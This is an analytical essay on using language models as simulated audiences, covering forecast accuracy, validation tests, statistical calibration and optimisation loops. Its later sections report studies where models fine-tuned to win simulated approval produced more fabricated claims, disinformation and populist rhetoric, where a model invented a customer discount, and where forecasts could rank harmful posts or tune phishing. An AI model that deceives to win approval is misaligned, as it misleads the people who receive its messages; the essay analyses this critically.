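Gaps in the training data are an obvious possible cause, since some groups write much less of the text that models learn from. *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a dissertation from the London School of Economics, compared three models' answers with those of 600 people in the United States and Egypt. The match was considerably worse for Egypt. The lower accuracy for poorer and less educated Americans also fits this explanation.

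Some groups are also harder to predict because their answers are less stable. When Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again two weeks later, the most and least consistent education groups differed by 3.5 points. The corresponding gap in the accuracy of simulations based on demographics was 6.9 points. So perhaps half of the accuracy gap would remain even if the model had equally good information about every group.

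Training models to be agreeable could explain the missing resistance. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further to give answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to like helpful, patient replies. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a review of earlier work, Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that such training made models' answers match public opinion less well. Peng and colleagues found that twins did worse when one answer was more socially acceptable than another, and they saw signs that the twins favoured the acceptable one. This explanation fits Chen's customers, but not models' tendency to exaggerate the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

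Stereotyped cues in the prompt explain that better. A prompt that mentions someone's party and little else tends to make the model answer as a typical party member. In a 2026 question-and-answer article, the Pew Research Center says studies of AI polling have found that models stereotype people, understate disagreement, and have more difficulty representing Republican views than Democratic ones. Adding more detail to the prompt doesn't necessarily help. When Park and colleagues used short personas that participants had written about themselves, the simulated answers still agreed with a demographic stereotype more often than with the person, by 15.6 percentage points.

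Models may also get reactions wrong because they don't know about recent events. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, compared AI twins with real polls. The twins came within 2.1 points of the polls on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The report is from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the result.

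Outdated information may not fully explain the errors. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, so a model can learn the usual answer from published polls without being able to predict how people would respond to anything else. Morris and colleagues report that more data and bigger models didn't help, which suggests that updating models on recent events isn't enough. Both explanations are a concern for writers, because nobody has polled people about a new message.

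Elections are a middle case, with plenty of polls but an unknown result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts of the gap between the two parties in 14 races. The synthetic data did somewhat worse, with a typical error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls on the same day.

### How much do interviews and fine-tuning repair?

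Defenders of audience simulation reply that these failures come from giving models too little information. In the best test of this, by Park and colleagues, an AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and views, and the participants also filled in surveys. The researchers then added the interviews and survey answers to the prompt, leaving out the answers they wanted to predict.

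| Measure | Demographics only | Interviews and surveys | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the person's | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (same person, two weeks later) |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

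The extra information removed roughly half of each distortion in the table. It also reduced the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 points to 2.7, no larger than the gap in people's own consistency. The simulations now agreed with the real person more often than with a demographic stereotype. Much shorter interviews might work nearly as well. With a random 80% of the transcript removed, a simulation based on the interview alone matched 67.1% of answers, compared with 69.4% for the whole interview.

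Fine-tuning helped further. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on the interviews and surveys together with other participants' answers to the target questions. It matched 75.2% of answers, and the typical distortion shrank by 69% instead of 54%. The same model fine-tuned with only demographics matched 62.2%, so the personal data still mattered. This method requires asking some real people the question first, so it can extend a survey to more people but not replace it.

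These results are much more encouraging than those of Peng and colleagues, whose twins improved little when given hundreds of answers. Newer models don't seem to be the main reason for the difference, since Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the twins' data, and nothing they tried achieved a correlation above 0.232.

The more likely reason is that Park and colleagues' data were more closely related to the questions being predicted. The interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and a basis for inferring about four in ten more. The survey answers came partly from the same survey as the questions being predicted. A twin's personality scores, by contrast, reveal little about whether the person it represents would share a particular article. An interview about someone's politics should therefore help forecast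 their reaction to a campaign leaflet, but it may not help forecast their reaction to a new shampoo.

There is less evidence that training fixes agreeableness. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) introduces CustomerLM, a simulated customer trained on conversations between crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. In one example, a sales agent keeps following up with a hesitant simulated customer, who first promises to think about it and later asks the agent to stop sending messages. Many real customers would react the same way. But this is a single conversation, and the crowdworkers were playing roles, with none of their own money at stake.

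Richer data from interviews and surveys also did not make models better at predicting choices about real money. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games for cash, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been about as accurate as the simulations. The simulated players were still too inclined to maximise their earnings, and fine-tuning made them too generous instead.

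## How should a forecast be tested before anyone relies on it?

Simulations built from two-hour interviews matched people's survey answers fairly well but did not predict their choices about real money, so accuracy on one task is weak evidence of accuracy on another. Before relying on a forecast, a writer needs a test on similar messages, readers and outcomes. The accuracy figures that companies advertise rarely come from such a test.

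### What "94%" leaves out

The communications firm FleishmanHillard sells *Sage Audiences*, a service that simulates how executives, journalists, investors and other groups will react to a message. The firm advertises "verified accuracy up to 94%", but doesn't say what the simulated audiences predicted, for how many messages, or how it decided that a prediction was right.

The scoring rule alone could produce a figure like this. Suppose real audiences give 20 messages average ratings between 60 and 70 out of 100. A program that predicts 65 for every message is never off by more than 5 points, so a company could call it at least 95% accurate. But it can't help anyone choose between the messages, because it gives them all the same score.

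The number of cases also matters. A forecaster with a true accuracy of 72% could get 16 of 17 predictions right (94%) by luck. Reporting the figure as "up to" 94% makes it even harder to interpret, because 94% is then the best result, not the average.

FleishmanHillard says its simulated audiences beat others built without suitable data or checks by an average of 15 percentage points. That comparison might show that its data help, but not whether the service beats a simple rule, a generic-reader prompt or the client's own staff.

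A correct accuracy figure can mislead if readers aren't told what it is relative to. The advertising agency Ogilvy reports that synthetic audiences trained on interviews "matched human survey responses with 85% accuracy". This figure comes from an earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that it is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a score of 85% means that the simulation matched 68% of their answers.

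Another seller, neuroflash, advertises "85–98% accuracy" above an article warning that such numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the method used. The polling company Gallup has promised to publish the methods, results and limitations of its tests of simulated respondents, which would let customers judge the tests.

### Building a test

Suppose a charity has run 250 experiments, each comparing two versions of an appeal email. It wants to know whether a language model can choose the better version of each future appeal.

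The charity should first write down the decision it is making, which is which version to send, and the outcome it wants to predict, which is donations within a month. Otherwise it may test whatever is easiest to measure, such as whether readers find each email moving, and adopt a model that predicts that reaction instead of donations.

Next, it should set aside its latest experiments, say the last 100, for testing and use only the other 150 to choose a model, a prompt and any correction factor. Trying many prompts on the same experiments makes the best one look better than it is. If 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60% and make unrelated mistakes, the luckiest will score about 67% on 150 pairs. Holding out experiments at random would also fix that problem, but the model could then learn from emails sent in the same week as the test emails, which it can't do when forecasting the response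 to next month's appeal.

The third step is to check for contamination. The charity's unpublished results are probably safe, but the results of public experiments may be in the model's training data. The study of 70 survey experiments addressed this by using results that appeared after the model's training data ended. Such care is unusual, and Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies in which only this study had compared model forecasts with human forecasts on new scenarios.

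A weaker check is whether the model can recite the test material. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, gave GPT-4o-mini the first four words of 300 Upworthy headlines and asked it to complete them. The average overlap with the real endings was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research had found for text that models had not memorised. The low overlap is reassuring, but a model that can't reproduce a headline could still have learned which kinds of headline did well at Upworthy.

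The charity then needs simple forecasts to compare with the model's. If the shorter email won 64% of past tests, a model that picks 65% of winners adds almost nothing to the rule of always choosing the shorter one. The charity should also compare the model's predicted effect sizes with a forecast of zero and with the average past effect. Staff should record their own choices before seeing any results. Without that record, the charity might replace good staff judgement with a worse model, or miss the chance to combine the two.

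Whoever runs the test should decide beforehand how to analyze the results, including what the main score is, how to treat ties and what result would justify using the model. Otherwise someone can drop the close pairs after learning that the model got them wrong. Planning also shows whether the test is large enough. With 100 pairs, a score of 65% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 56% to 74%.

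Finally, the charity should report separately how well the model predicts which email does better, how large the effects are, and how much donors' reactions vary, because a single combined score could hide a failure on one of these. A model that usually picks the better email may still predict effects twice their real size, which would make the fundraising budget badly wrong. A model that gets both the order and the size right may still give every simulated donor nearly the same reaction, so the charity wouldn't expect a minority to complain.

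### A public benchmark for simulated answers

Public benchmarks can help users decide which models to put through such a test. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of answers to multiple-choice questions by people from more than 130 countries. The questions cover political opinions, personality, moral dilemmas, risky choices, jokes and general knowledge. In one, participants choose whether to let a train kill five people or divert it to a track where it will kill two.

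The model has to forecast the share of people who choose each answer. Its score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where *P* is the real distribution of answers, *Q* is the forecast and *U* gives every answer the same share. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect forecast scores 100 and an even split scores 0.

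If 80% of people would divert the train, an even split is off by 30 points. A forecast of 62% is off by 18 points and scores 40. So does a forecast of 98%, which is wrong in the opposite direction. (For the published scores, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance across the whole dataset, so that questions with nearly even answers don't produce extreme values.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025, scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.80. Ten models scored below zero, which means their forecasts were worse than an even split. Models predicted survey opinions better than choices between actions, and they were especially bad at predicting conspiracy beliefs and how funny people find jokes. Scores fell when the prompt described a particular group, most of all when it described how religious the group was. The researchers had picked questions on which groups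 differ, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

Training models to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer made their forecasts up to 40 points better when people largely agreed, but worse when opinion was most divided.

All these models are now old. Across eight of them, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, so current models may well do better. But SimBench tests how well models forecast people's answers, not how well they forecast a message's effect on those answers. An even split across the possible answers is also an easy baseline to beat.

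### Exploring with simulations, confirming with people

Hullman and colleagues contrast two strategies for drawing conclusions about people from simulations. In heuristic validation, researchers compare simulated and human answers in some cases and, if they match well, use the simulation alone in similar cases. In statistical calibration, they collect some human answers to the question at hand and use them to correct the simulated ones.

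The heuristic strategy is weak because small errors can distort a comparison. Suppose a model rates appeal A 2 points too high and appeal B 2 points too low. Both ratings are close and the average error is zero, but the difference between A and B is wrong by 4 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. An analysis using those labels still had a bias of about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

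Simulated answers can safely replace human ones only if the model wasn't trained on the scenarios being tested and its errors don't change the quantity being measured. The first condition is hard to verify because many developers don't publish their training data. The second is even harder to verify, because a researcher who knew the errors were harmless would already know most of what the study was meant to find out.

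Simulation is more useful for exploration, when it is used only to choose what to test next. A charity with 50 drafts could simulate reactions to all of them and test the top five on real donors. That test will expose any bad drafts among the five but not any good ones the simulation discarded, so the charity should also test one or two of the rejected drafts.

The test should choose drafts by their rank, not by whether the simulated effect is statistically significant. In a study of psychology and management experiments by Cui and colleagues, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human experiment showed none. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts work and a model has both rates. It will flag about 8 of the 10 that work and 75 of the 90 that don't. Only about 10% of the flagged drafts will work, which is no better than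 choosing at random.

Ranking drafts also has limits, because the true differences between them are often small. Hullman and colleagues describe a set of simulated experiments that got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two failures were among the smaller effects. Anyone who claims that a message works, or sets a budget based on how well it works, therefore needs human data.

### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

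Statistical calibration can use a simulation without assuming that it is accurate. Suppose an audience has *N* members, *yᵢ* is person *i*'s real reaction and *f(xᵢ)* is the model's forecast for that person. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

The average reaction always equals the average forecast plus the average gap (reaction minus forecast). The average forecast is easy to get by simulating everyone, and a random sample of *n* real people provides an estimate of the average gap. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the idea to survey research of the 1970s. In machine learning it is called *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

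Suppose a model simulates 10,000 donors, who give an appeal an average rating of 62. The charity also asks 200 real donors, whose average rating is 55, while the model's average forecast for the same 200 is 60. The forecast for these donors was 5 points too high, so the combined estimate is 62 − 5 = 57. This is higher than 55 because it adjusts for the model's forecast that these 200 donors would rate the appeal 2 points lower than donors in general.

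How far to trust this adjustment depends on how well the model distinguishes keen people from reluctant ones. The general form therefore gives the adjustment a weight, λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_n + \lambda\left(\bar f_N - \bar f_n\right)$$

Here *ȳₙ* is the average human answer, *f̄ₙ* is the average forecast for the same people, and *f̄* with subscript *N* is the average over all the simulated people. A weight of 1 gives the estimate of 57, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. With unlimited simulations, *f̄* with subscript *N* has no sampling error, so the variance is

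$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}$$

where the σs are the standard deviations of the human answers and the forecasts, and ρ is the correlation between them. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight, and substituting it back gives the smallest variance:

$$\lambda^* = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_f}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*}) = (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}$$

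The human answers alone have a variance of σ² with subscript *y* divided by *n*, so the simulation multiplies it by 1 − ρ². In other words, *n* people become worth *n*/(1 − ρ²):

| Correlation between forecasts and people's answers | What 200 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 208 |
| 0.35 | 228 |
| 0.50 | 267 |
| 0.70 | 392 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb. In its simulations, its formulas worked well except when there were fewer than about 20 human answers.

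If the charity uses a weight of 1 and the forecasts vary as much as the answers do, a correlation of 0.50 brings no gain, and a correlation of 0.20 makes the variance 60% larger than with the human answers alone. The best weight avoids this, but the charity has to estimate it from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that when the forecasts are unrelated to people's answers, estimating the weight makes the combined estimate slightly worse than the one from human answers alone.

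The correlation in the table is between individual people's answers and the forecasts for them, not between forecast and actual effects across experiments, which was 0.81 for GPT-4. A generic-reader prompt gives the same forecast for everyone, so it can't make this estimate more precise, even if it ranks messages well. The digital twins of Peng and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.20 with the people they modeled. At that correlation, 200 people with forecasts would give an estimate only as precise as 208 people without them.

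Adding simulated answers to human ones has produced only small gains in practice. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was as informative as having at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In two social surveys with 100 human answers, the gain was up to 14%. Someone with enough human answers to estimate the gap between simulated and human responses may not need the simulated ones.

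The same correction works for treatment effects. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes methods that use predictions to supplement a randomised experiment, not to replace its participants. In one method, the model predicts each person's answer both with and without the message, and the average difference is the simulated effect. To correct this estimate, the researcher calculates how far human answers exceed the simulated ones on average, then adds that gap for people who saw the message and subtracts it for people who didn't.

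Suppose the simulated effect of a message is 7 points. People who saw the message gave answers 6 points below their forecasts, and people who didn't see it gave answers 2 points below theirs. The corrected effect is 7 − 6 + 2, or 3 points. If the model exaggerated the message's effect on everyone by another 4 points, the simulated effect would be 11 points, and people who saw the message would have given answers 10 points below their forecasts. The corrected effect would be 11 − 10 + 2, which is still 3 points.

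This gives an unbiased estimate even when the model is biased, provided that people are randomly assigned to see the message or not, the real and simulated people represent the same population, and the model makes its predictions without seeing the outcomes. Unbiased means correct on average across many possible samples, so the estimate from any one sample can still be wrong by chance.

*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), the guide to van Loon and Kanopka's software, shows how to divide a budget between people and predictions. With $5,000, at $5 per person and one cent per prediction, it recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated ones. This design would be as precise as an experiment on about 1,900 people, while spending the whole budget on people would pay for only 1,000. But van Loon and Kanopka invented the data for this example, with correlations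 of about 0.64 and 0.77 between predictions and answers. With a correlation of 0.20, the plan would be hardly more precise than paying 1,000 people.

### Can a simulation replace the live test?

The combined estimate needs human reactions to the new message. Persson and colleagues at Spotify ask when human data from past experiments would be enough. They treat the simulated reaction as a surrogate for the human one, much as medical researchers use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes.

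Their method first learns from past experiments what real outcome to expect for a given simulated reaction. For instance, a forecast click rate of 1.0% might usually go with a real rate of 0.9%, and a forecast of 1.2% with a real rate of 1.5%. If the model forecasts 1.0% and 1.2% for two new headlines, the calibrated difference is 0.6 points instead of 0.2. In general,

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\mu(X,Y^*)\mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(X,Y^*)\mid W=0]$$

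where *Y\** is the simulated reaction, *X* is the person's traits, *W* is 1 with the message and 0 without it, and μ is the average real outcome for people with those traits and that simulated reaction.

This works under two conditions. Surrogacy requires that once we know a person's traits and simulated reaction, also knowing which message they got doesn't improve our prediction of the real outcome. Surrogacy fails if, for example, one appeal contains a phrase that sends it to spam folders. Simulated donors read it anyway, so the same simulated reaction goes with fewer real donations for that appeal than for others. Comparability requires the relationship between simulated and real reactions to stay the same in the new experiment. It could fail if an earthquake made donors far more generous than they were in the charity's past tests.

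Persson and colleagues tried the method on 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. They had GPT-4o-mini forecast each headline's click rate ten times and averaged the forecasts.

| Estimate | Effect of a question headline on click rate, in percentage points | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw forecasts | −0.045 | 39% |
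| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The raw forecasts got the direction right but predicted only 39% of the effect's size. This fits Jung and An's finding that models underestimate how badly questions did at Upworthy. GPT-4 tends to make the opposite error in survey experiments, where it exaggerates effects. Shrinking every forecast by a standard factor to correct for that would have made this one worse.

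With the two more flexible calibration methods, the trees and the forest, the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. Persson and colleagues conclude that these methods close the gap, but their best estimates were still about a third below the human effect, and 417 tests are too few to show whether that difference is real.

Averaging several forecasts matters because random variation in the language model's answers weakens the calibration. Under a simple linear model, if this noise is as large as the real variation between forecasts, calibrating on single answers recovers only half the effect, while calibrating on averages of ten answers recovers 91%.

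Users can partly check surrogacy by learning the calibration on some past experiments, applying it to others and seeing whether the average error in each group is close to zero. A large error shows that something is wrong, but a small one doesn't guarantee that the next message will work through the same channels. Persson and colleagues therefore describe tests on simulated people as "correct only by assumption". The assumptions are hardest to defend for new kinds of message, where simulation would also save the most work.

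A small human pilot reduces this risk. Persson and colleagues suggest choosing its size *n* to minimise

$$L(n) = nc + N\ell\,\Pr(\text{serious error})$$

where *c* is the cost per pilot participant, *N* is the number of people who will get the message and ℓ is the loss per person if the forecast is seriously wrong. The chance of a serious error depends on *n*. Suppose a mistake would cost 20 cents for each of 100,000 recipients, and the forecast has a 30% chance of being seriously wrong. The expected loss is $6,000. If a pilot of 1,000 people at $1 each halves that chance, the total falls to $4,000, so the pilot is worth running.

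### When the model changes

All of this assumes that the model, prompt and settings stay the same. If any of them changes, the relationship between simulated and real reactions may change too, so earlier accuracy figures may no longer apply. Schröder and colleagues found that models' answers to the same scenarios differ substantially. Correction factors also differ between models, as they did between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

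Models also change quickly. On one day in July 2026, the benchmark run by Android Developers (2026) added eight models and archived six. Archiving a model doesn't mean its developer withdrew it, but a test that takes several months can easily end after most users have moved to a newer version.

A user should therefore record the exact model version, prompt, settings and date of every test, and keep a fixed set of past experiments to rerun whenever something changes. If the forecasts change, the user has to check them against the human results again before using the old correction. Keeping a copy of an open-weight model avoids forced changes, but the copy will gradually fall behind current events, so it also needs testing on recent messages.

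## Does forecasting reactions serve careful communication or manipulation?

Once forecasts are accurate enough to choose between drafts, a program can use them to improve a message. It writes several versions, forecasts the audience's reaction to each, keeps the best one, writes new versions of that and repeats. The same loop can help a hospital find the clearest way to explain a side effect or help a scammer find the phishing email that the most people will believe.

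The loop's output depends on which reaction it scores. In this invented example, a hospital has three drafts of a letter about a new drug, and a model forecasts two reactions to each:

| Draft | Readers who start the treatment | Readers who understand the main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 48% |
| B | 55% | 81% |
| C | 40% | 84% |

A loop keeps letter A if it scores letters on uptake, or letter C if it scores them on understanding. If the hospital wants uptake but will send only letters that at least 80% of readers understand, the loop should keep letter B.

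Neither forecast measures whether the letter is true. If draft B includes a made-up success rate, its scores won't show this, so the hospital has to check the facts separately and reject drafts that fail.

Readers may also object to the method even when every sentence is true. Most patients would probably be glad to hear that the hospital had tested its letter for clarity. They might feel differently if they learned it had tried fifty appeals to guilt on simulated parents and sent the most effective one. Asking whether the audience would accept the method if they knew about it doesn't always give a clear answer, since people disagree even about ordinary advertising. But a scam fails this test because it stops working once the victim knows what the message is for.

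### Choosing among thirty drafts

Liu and colleagues built a one-round version of the loop, Explore-Generate-Simulate, to help people with everyday communication. GPT-4 first suggests three ordinary pieces of advice and one unorthodox piece for a situation. It then writes three messages for each piece of advice and for each pair of pieces, 30 in total. Next, it lists the people whose reactions matter, gives each a weight and compares every pair of messages from each person's point of view. The system recommends the message that does best.

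The researchers tried this on eight scenarios and had 652 people in the UK rate the messages. Each message got 20 ratings on a scale from 0 (would badly hurt the speaker's goal) through 5 (would make little difference) to 10 (would help a great deal). The table compares the chosen draft with the average of all 30 drafts and with messages that GPT-4 wrote after reasoning about the situation, without simulating anyone. The last column shows the share of message pairs on which the simulated audience agreed with the human ratings.

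| Scenario | GPT-4 with reasoning | Average of 30 drafts | Chosen draft | Pair agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline statement after a crash | 5.98 | 6.03 | 7.95 | 63% |
| Phone launch | 5.95 | 6.03 | 7.05 | 67% |
| Haggling over a vase | 5.98 | 5.95 | 5.85 | 53% |
| Barista and customer | 5.78 | 4.08 | 5.40 | 64% |
| Sharing secrets | 4.17 | 5.36 | 5.55 | 78% |
| Dating profile | 6.48 | 5.41 | 5.05 | 41% |
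| White lie on a date | 6.02 | 6.75 | 6.70 | 43% |
| Marriage argument | 6.70 | 6.18 | 7.80 | 65% |
| Average | 5.88 | 5.72 | 6.42 | 59% |

The chosen draft beat GPT-4 with reasoning in five of the eight scenarios and GPT-4 without reasoning in six, although the paper's text gives the second number as eight. The average draft was no better than what GPT-4 wrote with reasoning, so the improvement came from choosing among the drafts. All of the improvement was in four scenarios (the crash, the phone, the barista and the marriage). In the two dating scenarios, the simulated audience's judgments matched people's less often than a coin toss would have.

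The ratings measure how effective people thought each message would be. O'Keefe's review found that such judgements are right about which of two messages is more persuasive only 58% of the time, so a rating of 7.95 for the airline's statement is weak evidence that the statement would restore passengers' trust.

Choosing well also requires an accurate description of the audience. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 play a Reddit user and predict which of two comments had received more upvotes, using 100 pairs from each of five forums. When they told GPT-4 that the user liked funny comments, accuracy on a cooking forum rose from 60% to 70.5%, but on a social science forum that requires serious answers with sources, it fell from 79.4% to 61.9%. A system that chooses messages using the wrong description would therefore favor jokes for readers who don't want them.

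Some of the scenarios show how hard it can be to separate tact from deception. In one, a teenager thinks his date's new jacket looks bad but wants to compliment it. In the draft GPT-4 preferred in the paper's example, he tells her that the jacket brings out the sparkle in her eyes and that he can see how happy it makes her. The compliment is meant to leave a false impression, but many people would accept it as kindness. In the phone launch, the unorthodox advice was to offer the first 100 customers another 50% off, a discount GPT-4 had made up. A script that promised it would be honest only if the company agreed to provide it.

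Liu and colleagues warn that scammers could use the same system to improve phishing emails. In 2023, having one simulated audience compare all 30 drafts cost about $15 and took two to four hours, so the cost would have deterred few scammers.

### Forecasting which messages do harm

Forecasts can make a harmful message more dangerous even if a person wrote it. In a 2024 working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to forecast how vaccine-related Facebook posts would affect people's intention to get vaccinated. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.49 with the posts' actual harm to those intentions. If forecasts and effects follow a bell curve, GPT-4 would pick the more harmful of two posts about 66% of the time.

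Someone choosing from a large pile of posts could gain more than this suggests. If the true effects have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the forecasts, the post with the most extreme forecast will on average beat the average post by

$$\text{real gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

where *m* with subscript *n* is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.04 for 30 and 2.51 for 100. With a correlation of 0.49, the top-ranked of 100 posts would therefore be about 1.2 standard deviations more harmful than the average one.

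Developers train models to refuse requests that look malicious, but a request to rank existing posts can look like research, and often it is research. A health agency could use the same ranking to decide which posts to answer first. This is one reason restrictions on simulating harmful messages are hard to design. The test also measured stated intentions, so it doesn't show how many vaccinations the most harmful posts would prevent.

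### Training a model to win approval

The loop can also change the model that writes the drafts. El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. They use their title, *Moloch's Bargain*, to mean competitive success that a model achieves by becoming less honest or more harmful.

In the sales setting, each model wrote pitches for 1,024 electronic products from their Amazon descriptions. GPT-4o-mini played twenty personas, who each read two pitches for the same product, wrote their thoughts and chose a pitch. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the pitch that most personas preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the personas' thoughts. They did the same with campaign statements based on the biographies of congressional candidates and with social media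 posts based on news articles.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items. GPT-4o checked the messages for claims that the source didn't support. These are the results for text feedback, which generally won more contests:

| Setting | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Messages flagged as false or misleading, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
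| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The share of campaign statements with populist rhetoric also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. The share of social media posts that encouraged harmful behaviour rose from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama. These problems increased even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

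Many of the false claims were small. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

The abstract makes the trade-off sound more dramatic than it was. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure means that Llama won 56.3% of its contests, and there were no actual purchases. It also comes from training without text feedback, while the deception figure comes from training with it. Deceptive pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of the total, or about three more in every thousand. This rise could easily be noise, because GPT-4o's repeated checks of the untrained model alone ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

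On social media, Qwen won 57.5% of its contests while its share of posts with disinformation nearly tripled, an increase far larger than the variation between checks. But Llama won more contests while making fewer false claims, so winning doesn't require deception.

False claims can't explain most of the models' advantage either. Suppose every post that GPT-4o flagged won its contest, and would otherwise have won half the time. GPT-4o flagged 4.8% of Qwen's posts, so this would account for 2.4 of the 7.5 percentage points by which Qwen exceeded an even score. For Llama's sales pitches, it would account for 1.3 of 5.9 points. Unless GPT-4o missed many falsehoods, a company could discard every flagged message and keep most of the benefit.

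### What twenty simulated readers can show

The experiment's design made deception more likely to succeed because the personas saw only the two competing messages, without the product description, biography or article. A message could win their votes by inventing a silicone case, and they had no way to check the claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the problem.

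The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. In a second version, they replaced the personas' biographies with demographic details such as age, education and income. The trained models again won more contests. On average, populism rose by 19% and misrepresentation in sales by 18%, relative to the untrained models. But election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6%.

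The main comparison also cannot isolate the effect of competing for approval, because the baseline model had no extra training. Fine-tuning a small model on its own writing may make it less careful with facts, regardless of which drafts the audience prefers. Training another copy on randomly chosen drafts would separate the two explanations.

El and Zou checked one result with people by showing them pairs of product descriptions, one written by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asking which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as the 55.9% in simulation. This is good evidence that feedback from a simulated audience can improve a message for real readers, at least in their stated preferences. It is weak evidence about elections or social media, where nobody ran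 such a check, or about how buyers would react if a case described as silicone turned out to be made of something else.

### How a loop exploits a simulator's mistakes

A draft can get a high forecast because people will like it or because the simulator overrates it, and nothing in the loop distinguishes the two cases. In the haggling scenario, GPT-4's unorthodox advice was to offer to promote the seller's work on social media in return for a discount. The chosen draft included this offer, but people rated the messages with it 5.56 on average and the others 6.20. When Liu and colleagues removed the messages with this offer, the chosen draft's rating rose from 5.85 to 6.60. But they already knew that people disliked the offer, and a user haggling over a vase would not know that.

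Comparing more drafts makes the problem worse. Take the invented forecaster from the discussion of megastudies, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 points while the true effects have one of only 1 point. If the errors are unrelated to the true effects, the forecasts have a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or 3.16 points. The correlation is 0.32. This table shows how far the draft with the highest forecast would beat the average draft:

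| Drafts compared | Gain according to the forecast | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 30 | 6.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 | 10.3 points | 1.0 points |

Only about a tenth of the forecast gain is real, because the real share equals the square of the correlation between forecast and actual effects. Going from 30 drafts to 1,000 adds nearly 4 points to the forecast but only 0.4 points to the actual effect. Choosing the draft with the highest forecast is still useful, since it beats the average draft, but a rising forecast is poor evidence that the message is improving.

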